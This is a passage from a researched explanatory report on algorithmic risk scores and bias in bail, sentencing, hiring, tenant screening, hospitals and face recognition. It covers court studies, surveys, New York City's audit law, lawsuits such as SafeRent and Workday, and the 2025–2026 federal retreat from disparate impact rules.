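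The method subtracts the change among high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation, from the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants. In an invented example, decisions without money bail rise after the reform from 40% to 62% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and from 20% to 22% for high-risk defendants. The 2-point rise presumably reflects other changes in the courts. Subtracting it from the 22-point rise leaves 20 points, a 50% increase on the original 40%. Albright's actual estimate was also a 50% increase.

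Part of that increase could have come from judges who had not considered the scores before the policy required it. Albright estimated that judges had already used the scores in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

She suggests that the recommendation made judges more willing to be lenient because a judge who followed official advice can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. The clearest support comes from people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could learn nothing new about them from a score, yet lenient decisions in their cases rose by about 15 percentage points.

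By early 2016, more than half of the reform's initial gain had disappeared. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the reform, told The Intercept (2020) that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

Judges also departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same risk. This can create a gap even if both groups benefit. Suppose that, at a given score, judges used to release half of each group without money bail and now release 80% of White defendants and 70% of Black defendants. The actual difference may have arisen because individual judges treated the two groups differently, or because judges in mostly White counties followed the advice more closely. Ben Green and Yiling Chen also found unequal responses to risk scores in a 2019 laboratory experiment, which makes the first explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out the second.

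### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia gave judges a risk score for felony sentencing, with explicit instructions that it should help lower the prison population. An early version of Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that judges responded to the score by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. These changes offset each other, so there was no net reduction in imprisonment. The study also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

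The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. Age may be one reason. Albright cites the Virginia research among studies suggesting that people respond to scores differently depending on a defendant's age or social class. A 19-year-old can score high because young people reoffend more often, while a judge may see youth as a reason for mercy. Someone who measured only reoffending would then see the judge's override as a mistake.

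Stevenson and Doleac also found racial disparities in the score itself, according to a 2021 announcement of a talk by Stevenson (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*). Those disparities do not establish whether sentences became more unequal. If judges mostly ignored the high scores of young Black defendants, for example, the sentences could be less unequal than the scores.

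### The case for letting the algorithm decide

The strongest argument for algorithms comes from a study of bail decisions in New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions with those an algorithm would have made. It estimated that, by following the algorithm, the city could reduce crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without more crime. The city could do either while also reducing racial disparities among those in jail.

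Such a comparison also has to deal with selective labels, and differences between judges help with that. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 cases at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 commit a crime or miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 do.

The algorithm then starts with the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and jails the 100 with the highest predicted risk. Because the judge released all 900, we know how each of them behaved. If 60 of those 100 committed a crime or missed court, only 120 of the remaining 800 did. The strict judge also released 800 defendants, and 150 of them committed a crime or missed court, so the algorithm did better at the same release rate.

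This works only if both judges receive similar cases. If the strict judge works on weekend nights, when police bring in more violent suspects, a higher failure rate is weak evidence about the judge's skill. The judges must also affect the outcome only through the release decision. If the strict judge also orders closer supervision, that might prevent some crimes or catch more missed appointments. The lenient judge's choices matter too, because that judge picked the first 100 people to jail. If that judge was unusually good at spotting danger, part of the algorithm's apparent success is due to the judge.

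The method also can't test what would happen if someone whom every judge jails were released. The estimate that New York could jail far fewer people therefore needs a further assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved. If judges jail people partly for good reasons that aren't recorded, a model trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk of releasing the jailed ones.

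Even so, there is good evidence that judges make avoidable mistakes. In a 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that a key problem is that judges mistake noise for signal, as they might with a defendant's manner in court. Courthouse News reports a later estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

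The simulated gains depend on the algorithm making the decision, but in nearly every court the judge makes it. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) contrasts Kleinberg's promising estimates with several studies of real policy changes, in which risk assessments did not fulfil their potential. Both findings can be right, because even when a score predicts better than judges do, they can ignore it in the cases where it would have helped.

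### Measuring discrimination by judges

An algorithm's bias should also be compared with the discrimination already present in court. A gap in release rates alone can't measure that discrimination, because the groups may differ in their risk of missing court or being arrested again. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used differences between New York judges to separate discrimination from these differences in risk.

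Suppose that judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of White defendants see misconduct among 5%, 10% and 15% of those they release. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 20%, an estimate of the risk among all White defendants, including those in jail. Suppose the same exercise gives 30% for Black defendants. It is then possible to compare people who would have behaved in the same way:

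| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct | 200 | 300 |
| Released, of these | 80 (40%) | 90 (30%) |
| Would not commit misconduct | 800 | 700 |
| Released, of these | 720 (90%) | 560 (80%) |
| Released overall | 80% | 65% |

The records contain the number of people released and how they behaved. Only the totals of 200 and 300 come from the extended lines, and the totals of 800 and 700 follow from them. The overall gap in release rates is 15 points, but the gap among people who would behave the same way is 10 points. Two-thirds of the overall gap is therefore disparate impact in the judges' decisions, and the rest reflects the difference in measured risk.

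The numbers in the table are invented, but Arnold and colleagues also found a figure of two-thirds in New York. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race to help estimate a defendant's risk.

The estimate assumes that the lines continue as expected. If the defendants whom even lenient judges jail are much more dangerous than the line implies, the true totals will be higher than estimated. Having more judges with very high release rates reduces this problem, because the line doesn't have to be extended as far. Bias in arrests can also distort the estimate, since heavier policing of Black people would make Black defendants look riskier and the judges' decisions look fairer than they are.

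The same approach, applied to a sophisticated machine learning model in New York City, revealed discrimination against Black defendants even though the model's training data didn't include race. An algorithm could therefore reduce the racial gap that judges create and still discriminate. A city deciding whether to use one needs to know the size of the gap under judges and under the algorithm.

### Why some places gained and others did not

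A score can change decisions only where it disagrees with what people already do. Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA, so when they followed it more often, they gave fewer people cash bail. Dane County's commissioners were already more lenient than the PSA, so it could do little to reduce bail there. A county could predict much of this before buying a score by running it on last year's cases and counting, for each race, how often it was harsher than the actual decision and how often it was more lenient.

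Judges' freedom to override a score also matters. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), reviewing Kentucky and Virginia, argue that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Kentucky later introduced a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, which cut total hours in detention by 43% (Albright, 2025, *No Money Bail, No Problems?*). Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The programme probably worked because it didn't need each judge's agreement. But it covered only low-level cases, where mistakes do less harm, and the Dane County results are a reason not to extend automatic decisions to scores that judges can improve on.

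In the hiring study by Wilson and colleagues, participants who chose without advice treated the groups equally, so biased software could only introduce bias. Real recruiters may start out less fair. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study by Pisanelli in which the gap between men's and women's interview invitations was almost two-thirds smaller when a simple language model screened applicants than when recruiters did. The software did the screening itself, so the study doesn't show what would happen if recruiters could overrule it.

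Finally, the decision has to make a difference to the person. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups: (1) people who would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, (2) people who would be arrested either way, (3) people whom bail would keep from crime, and (4) people whom it would push into crime. An ordinary risk score does not separate group 2 from group 3, since both would offend if released without bail. Jailing someone in group 2 may only delay a crime, and requiring bail from someone in group 4 causes one. The researchers propose scores that account for the likely outcome of each possible decision and let a court give extra weight to the harm of unnecessary detention.

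Such scores would need better evidence than most courts collect. In the meantime, a court could record each override along with the defendant's score and race. With those records, Kentucky could have noticed early in the reform that judges were following its recommendation less often for Black defendants, and asked those judges why.

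## Surveys and audits: how common the systems are and who checks them

The trials show how scores change decisions in particular courts or experiments. Their national effect depends on how many employers, hospitals, landlords and courts use scores, and how many of them check for bias. Surveys measure some of this, but an employer that "uses AI" may use it for anything from rejecting applicants to scheduling their interviews.

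### Employers and the 90% figure

Bommasani and colleagues cite the widely repeated figure that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. It probably comes from *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. *Hidden Workers* surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in January and February 2020. It found that 94% of employers used recruiting software to filter or rank applicants for middle-skill jobs, and 92% did so for high-skill jobs.

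Those percentages can only describe employers that already had such software, because just 63% of the sample did. The share was higher in the United States, at 75%. If American users behaved like the rest, the share of all US employers in the survey would be:

0.75 × 0.94 ≈ 71%

Much of this filtering didn't need AI. Nearly half of the employers (48%) filtered middle-skill applicants by whether they had a gap of more than six months in their work history. A simple rule can do that, and it can exclude people who stopped work to look after a child or recover from an illness. Most employers (88%) said they screened out qualified high-skill candidates who didn't match the exact criteria in the job description.

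More recent surveys cover AI specifically. SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. The report gives two totals for the sample, 1,908 and 1,722, and SHRM did not weight the answers to match employers in general. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* describes a poll of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume Genius, a company that sells help with résumés.

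| Survey | What the employer does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SHRM | Uses AI in human resources | 39% |
| SHRM | Uses AI in recruiting | 27% |
| Resume Genius | Uses AI somewhere in hiring | 79% |
| Resume Genius | Uses AI to screen or rank applications | 35% |

If the 35% is a share of the companies that use AI, it equals about 28% of all companies polled, close to SHRM's 27% for recruiting. SHRM's figure also includes tasks such as scheduling interviews, so fewer than 27% may let AI judge applicants. But some respondents may not realise that their recruiting software contains AI. A quarter to a third of employers is a reasonable guess, and much safer than 90%.

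The share of applicants who face these systems could be far higher than the share of employers that use them, because large employers use them more. In SHRM's survey, 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 staff used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. For example, if nine small firms without AI receive 20 applications each and one large firm with AI receives 5,000, the large firm makes up 10% of the employers but receives 97% of the applications.

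### Hospitals

Better figures exist for hospitals because the American Hospital Association regularly surveys them nationwide. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 responses from 2023, according to a research brief from the University of Minnesota. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. These checks were local, according to Healthcare Dive. Local checks matter because a model that works equally well for every group where its developers tested it can still fail some patients elsewhere.

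By the 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive models, and 74% of those users said they had checked for bias. The apparent jump from 44% to 74% comes mostly from a difference in counting. The higher figure includes hospitals that had checked only a few of their models, and on that basis the 2023 figure was already 73%. The share that had checked all or most of their models rose from 44% to 57%, which is a more modest improvement. It still leaves about three in ten of all hospitals using predictive models without reporting that they had checked most of them for bias:

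0.71 × (1 − 0.57) ≈ 31%

The hospitals reported these answers themselves. Only about half of those invited responded in 2024, though the analysts adjusted for differences between those that did and those that did not.

"Predictive model" is also a broad term. Over 90% of users used the models to predict how inpatients' health would develop, 67% for scheduling and 61% for billing. A scheduling model can also do harm, for example when clinics double-book patients predicted to miss appointments, but the stakes are usually lower than in deciding who gets treatment.

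Models were used by 86% of hospitals in larger systems and 37% of independent hospitals. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to check their models. Of the hospitals that used models, 80% got at least some from the company that supplies their electronic records, so one company's mistake could affect many hospitals that lack the staff to find it.

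A hospital that reports checking for bias may have used the wrong test. The care management score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed a bias check that compared scores with patients' later costs, even though it ranked Black patients too low for how sick they were.

### Landlords and courts

There seems to be no national count of landlords who use screening scores. The closest substitute is TechEquity's survey, in which almost two-thirds of landlords had received an AI-generated score or recommendation. But the survey covers only California, and landlords may not know how a screening company produces its scores.

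The main estimate for courts, that over 60% of Americans live in a jurisdiction with risk assessment tools, dates from 2019, and counties may have adopted or dropped tools since then. It counts residents, not defendants, and does not separate bail from sentencing or measure how closely judges follow the scores.

Governments can struggle to count even their own systems. New York City publishes an annual list of algorithmic tools, and a spokesperson told City & State (2026) that the March edition listed a record number. But the city relies on its agencies to report what they use, so a longer list could mean more tools or better reporting.

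### New York City's audit law

A law that makes employers publish their test results could provide better evidence than a survey. New York City was the first place to require this for commercial hiring systems. It enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must pay for an independent audit every year and post a summary on its website. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people, or how highly it scores them, by sex, by race and by the two combined. The summary gives each group's impact ratio, the figure used in the four-fifths rule. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day.

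Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it might face a claim under discrimination law. Auditors can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and employers can pool their data with other clients of the same vendor, which can hide gaps in individual jobs.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three ways a tool can qualify: the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

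The same software can therefore be covered by the law at one company but not at another. Suppose one employer gives an AI score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and work experience 30% each, so the law applies. A second employer buys the same model but gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it can argue that the law does not apply. If the second employer refuses to interview anyone with a low score, it seems to be relying on the score alone for those people. But the employer itself judges whether the law applies, and applicants can't see how it weighs the score.

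### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, shows how little employers disclosed under this system. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers also emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

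The other 95% of those employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, or may have sent notices by email. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because outsiders can't distinguish an employer that broke the law from one that had nothing to disclose. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or shops.

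Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

Selective publication could explain the difference. If 60 of 100 tools pass the four-fifths rule, but employers publish results for only 20 of those and one of the 40 that fail, 95% of the published audits will show a pass. The study can't prove that this happened, but employers have a clear reason to do it, because a bad ratio can help someone sue them and a missing audit is hard to challenge.

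### Who enforces the law

Enforcement depends mostly on complaints, but applicants rarely know enough to make one. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline to test the complaints process, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that staff told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

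DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on issues such as the auditor's independence and the data used. All 32 had already published an audit, so the review did not measure how many employers should have published one but didn't.

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. The first point is weak, because a department that waits for complaints and receives few will find little evidence either way. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to study why people complain so rarely or to create a process for finding violations without a complaint.

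This may be changing. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that DCWP will enforce the law more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. The forecast covers the department's work in general, and hiring audits may not be a priority.

### Duties elsewhere

Few other places have copied the requirement to publish an audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes newer state laws that rely more on notices and liability. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect or from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also notify employees when they use AI for decisions such as hiring or promotion, but as of June 2026 the state had postponed the rules on what that notice must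 contain.

From 1 October 2027, Connecticut's law will require employers to tell applicants and staff which tool they use, what it is for and what data it analyses. Legislators removed an earlier requirement to explain the main reasons for an unfavourable decision. The law does not require a bias audit, but courts may consider an employer's testing when someone sues, which gives employers some reason to test.

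California took a similar approach in civil rights rules that took effect in October 2025. The rules don't require an audit, but evidence of testing can matter in a discrimination case. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (July 2026) described employers' obligations there as increasingly complex. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering housing, lending and health care as well as jobs, but has postponed its start at least once, from February to June 2026.

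The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to examine their training data for possible bias. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

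Human resources staff would have to carry out these duties, but 57% of those SHRM surveyed in states with laws on AI in employment were unaware of the laws. Only 12% said they had put policies in place to comply.

### Counting systems and measuring harm

None of these figures measures what happened to the people scored. If the share of employers using AI doubled, rejected applicants could be worse off, or better off if the software replaced recruiters who were more biased. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar applicants judged with and without the software. Audits under Local Law 144 come closer to measuring outcomes because they report selection rates, but they have the same gaps as the pymetrics records.

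The law could still produce much more useful records. DCWP keeps no central collection of audits, so researchers have to search one company website at a time. The city could require a short public statement from every employer that scores applicants with software, including those that believe the law does not cover their tools. The statement would name the vendor, give selection rates for each job and explain any claimed exemption. Researchers could then count the employers using each system, and DCWP would know which claims to check without waiting for a complaint.

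## Lawsuits and the legal test for unequal outcomes

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that can't be obtained through surveys or audit laws. But very few cases reach a judgment on the evidence, the only stage at which a court decides whether a system discriminated. A complaint contains only allegations. If the company asks for a dismissal, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would break the law. Many of the cases that survive this stage settle, usually with no admission of fault.

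### The voucher that the score left out

Mary Louis, a Black woman who worked as a security guard, applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021. Her credit score was low, but she had references showing she had paid her rent on time for more than 15 years, and a government housing voucher that would cover part of her rent. The screening company SafeRent gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord decline her application. The management company told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

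Louis and others sued SafeRent in 2022. Their central claim, according to the National Consumer Law Center's case summary, *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al* (2022), was that SafeRent gave disproportionately low scores to Black and Hispanic applicants with vouchers, even though the vouchers paid the vast majority of their rent. If the rent is $1,500 a month and the voucher covers $1,100, the tenant has to pay $400, but a score that ignores the voucher rates her as if she had to pay the full $1,500.

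SafeRent, a screening company, argued that landlords, not SafeRent, decide who gets a home. In July 2023, the judge largely refused to dismiss the case and held that a screening company could be liable for a racial disparity under the Fair Housing Act, the main federal law against housing discrimination.

That same month, a federal judge in Connecticut reached the opposite conclusion about the same company, formerly called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. The case concerned a different product, which had reported a disqualifying criminal record for Mikhail Arroyo, a disabled man whose mother wanted him to move in with her. The record was a dismissed shoplifting charge. After a full trial, the judge ruled that the Act did not cover the company because the landlord had chosen the screening criteria and made the decision. Neither ruling binds other courts.

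SafeRent settled the Massachusetts case for about $2.3 million, including legal fees, and a judge gave final approval in November 2024. The company admitted no fault and said it still believed its scores complied with the law. For five years, it cannot give landlords a score for an applicant with a voucher unless an independent expert has validated the score. The case was a private class action, and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the tenants' reading of the law but was not a party.

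Because the case settled, no court compared refusal rates by race or tested whether low-scoring voucher holders paid their rent less reliably than high-scoring ones. The case is still good evidence of how a landlord can come to rely on a score that omits something as basic as who will pay the rent.

### Workday and the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* also centers on a vendor's responsibility for its customers' decisions. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023, alleging that companies using the software had turned him down for more than 100 positions. He said one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

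US employment law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could count as an agent if employers had given it part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates, as Mobley alleged. Otherwise, an employer could delegate its screening to a vendor that discrimination law didn't cover. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but let the disparate impact claims go ahead.

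In May 2025, the judge allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's tools had declined to recommend since September 2020. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the group could be very large. But the certification is preliminary, and applicants have to opt in. The ruling means that their situations seem similar enough to consider together. It does not establish that the software marked them down for their age. Mobley's race and disability claims are not part of the collective.

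A long run of rejections proves little without more information. Suppose that each employer hires 2% of its applicants. With no discrimination at all, someone who applies to 100 of them has about a 13% chance of getting no offer:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If employers normally let half of applicants past the first stage, 100 rejections at that stage would be very unlikely to be bad luck, but they could still reflect a weak application. To distinguish age discrimination from weak applications, the plaintiffs need Workday's recommendation rates for older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. They may eventually get those rates through the lawsuit.

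Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, as two federal appeals courts had held. Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026). She also dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim, because the plaintiffs had not explained in their complaint how the software could disadvantage a cancer survivor with asthma. Three weeks later the plaintiffs tried again, alleging that the tools used employment gaps, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment, all of which often correlate with such conditions. Nobody has yet tested this allegation of discrimination by proxy against the software.

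The other dispute was whether California's civil rights law protects applicants who live elsewhere. The judge called Workday's argument against applying the law "odd" because it would seem to expose the California-based company to the laws of every other state and country instead, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The latest major ruling appears to be from June 2026, when the court let both the disability claim and the California claims go forward (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

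Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". If true, this would be a good defense against a claim of intentional discrimination, but a weak one against a claim about proxies for age, such as graduation dates.

In a separate case against another vendor, Eightfold AI, the plaintiffs do not need to compare outcomes between groups. They allege that Eightfold used unverified outside sources to compile reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, and ranked the applicants by "likelihood of success". If the plaintiffs win, applicants might learn what such reports contain, which would make the reports easier to check for bias.

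### Arrests after a face-recognition match

Police use face-recognition software to compare an image, often a still from a security camera, with a database of photographs. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and young daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The software had matched a poor-quality image of the thief with an old driving licence photo of Williams. A security contractor who had not witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of photos. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

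The second identification added little evidence, because the software had chosen Williams for his resemblance to the thief. Even a real eyewitness may pick the person who looks most like the culprit, and a database of millions is likely to contain a close lookalike. Many systems also return a list of the closest faces however poor the match, so a search can produce a suspect even when the culprit is not in the database.

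By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans, most of them Black, whom police wrongfully arrested after a face-recognition match. The true number could be higher because police often do not disclose that they used the software. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches.

Controlled tests are better for comparing groups. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms on millions of photographs. When comparing two photos, many of the algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for White faces. In database searches, the type police run, false matches were more common for Black women. The gaps varied greatly between algorithms, and some of the most accurate had hardly any.

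Even with a low error rate, a search of a large database can return many false matches. Suppose a database contains 500,000 photos from each of two groups, and the software confuses people only with others in their own group. It wrongly matches one photo in 500,000 for group A and one in 50,000 for group B. On average, a search for a suspect from group A then returns one innocent person, while a search for a suspect from group B returns ten.

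NIST's results are several years old, and newer algorithms make fewer mistakes. But the tests mostly used photos from official sources, such as mugshots and visa applications, which are much clearer than a typical security image. The tests also measured only the software, not how police use its results. In the arrests, police treated a possible lead as an identification.

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers would not arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one. This rule would help innocent people of every race, even if the software stayed the same.

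Williams's main constitutional claim was that the police had arrested him without sufficient evidence, so he did not have to prove that the software made more mistakes about Black people. A constitutional claim of racial discrimination would have been harder because *Washington v. Davis* (1976) requires proof of a discriminatory purpose, and a difference in error rates does not prove one. Employment and housing discrimination laws do not always require that proof.

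### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

The Supreme Court established disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required certain workers to have a high school diploma or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court still held the requirements unlawful.

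Congress wrote the test into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is critical of the test, sets out its three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
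3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

This test suits opaque scores because the first step concerns results. A rejected applicant does not have to find a biased line of code or an incriminating email, or prove a motive, which a model does not have. The second step requires the employer to provide an explanation, and it can test the score or ask its vendor to do so. At the third step, it matters that developers can often find a less discriminatory model of similar accuracy.

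In a case like Louis's, the tenants would first compare how often the score led landlords to refuse applicants of different races. The company would have to show that the score predicted unpaid rent, including among people with vouchers. The tenants could then propose a version that counted the voucher as income. If that version predicted unpaid rent equally well and led landlords to refuse fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, the tenants should win.

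The first step can still be very difficult. Applicants rarely know who else applied, let alone everyone's race and score. They also have to identify which practice caused the disparity, which is hard if an employer combines a score with an interview and a recruiter's opinion. As an exception, Title VII lets a court examine the whole process if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This exception could become important for hiring systems whose users cannot tell what caused a rejection.

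Title VII also limits how an employer can fix a disparity. Since 1991, it has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. Separate thresholds can equalise error rates in theory, but this rule makes them generally unlawful for hiring tests. An employer has to change what the test measures, how it weighs the results or the cut-off it applies to everyone.

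### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, as summarised in Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a law that Congress passed, but it can change the regulations that agencies write and the cases they pursue. By September 2025, the housing department, HUD, was prioritising claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

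In December 2025, the Justice Department published a final rule removing disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which prohibits racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including many police forces and courts. The department reasoned that Title VI covers only intentional discrimination. The Transportation Department took the same step in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department did so in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department also issued its own final rule, and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines the rule's possible effects on racial disparities in care.

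The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI over unintentional disparities, so enforcement depended on the agencies. After these changes, a patient who loses a place in a care programme because a score predicts spending instead of illness has little recourse under Title VI without evidence of intent.

Housing is different because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate impact claims. HUD had issued a regulation on these claims in 2013. The first Trump administration replaced it in 2020 with a version more favourable to defendants, a federal court blocked that version, and the Biden administration restored the original in 2023. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed removing the regulation and leaving the question to the courts. Some commentary, including Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*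 (2026), describes the regulation as already removed, but HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule.

The employment guidelines date from 1978 and contain the four-fifths rule. Under them, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which means producing evidence that it measures or predicts something the job requires. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the guidelines were unconstitutional. It proposed a much narrower reading of all three steps:

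| Step | 1978 guidelines and Title VII | June 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The worker identifies a practice that causes it | The worker must also allege specific facts about the cause from the start and exclude outside causes |
| Justification | The employer validates the procedure | Tests and background checks are presumed job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary practices fail |
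| Alternative | Employers should look for alternatives when they validate a test | The worker must prove that an alternative works equally well, including on cost |

The second change matters most for an opaque score. An employer that had to validate a hiring model would need evidence that people with high scores did better work. If the law presumes that the model is job-related, the employer may never have to collect that evidence, and a rejected applicant has no way to collect it. The third change adds to the problem, because someone can hardly build an equally good alternative without access to the model and its training data.

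In July 2026, the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, said she expected a future proposal to address the guidelines, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The commission later sent a proposed withdrawal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In October, it also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

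TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards. TrustList is a minor website, and NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) describes another vote that day without mentioning the guidelines, so the report is best treated as unconfirmed. Four federal bodies adopted the guidelines together, so a vote by one may not rescind the others' versions.

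The vote that NPR describes ended a 1966 requirement for large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. It had applied to tens of thousands of companies, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The reports counted workers, not rejected applicants, so they could not by themselves reveal a biased hiring score, but investigators used them to decide which employers to examine. Lucas says the EEOC can still subpoena data, but that power does not help it make that choice. Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the change, said that erasing the data would make discrimination "harder to prove."

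### Does the test lead to racial balancing?

The government's main objection is that employers will make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Its chief example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam, and White firefighters scored higher than others. The city feared a disparate impact claim and threw out the results, so people who had earned a promotion lost it because of the racial pattern in the scores. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that employers face this pressure constantly because almost every job requirement affects some group more than another. It concludes that the disparate impact test is constitutional only when used to detect likely intentional discrimination.

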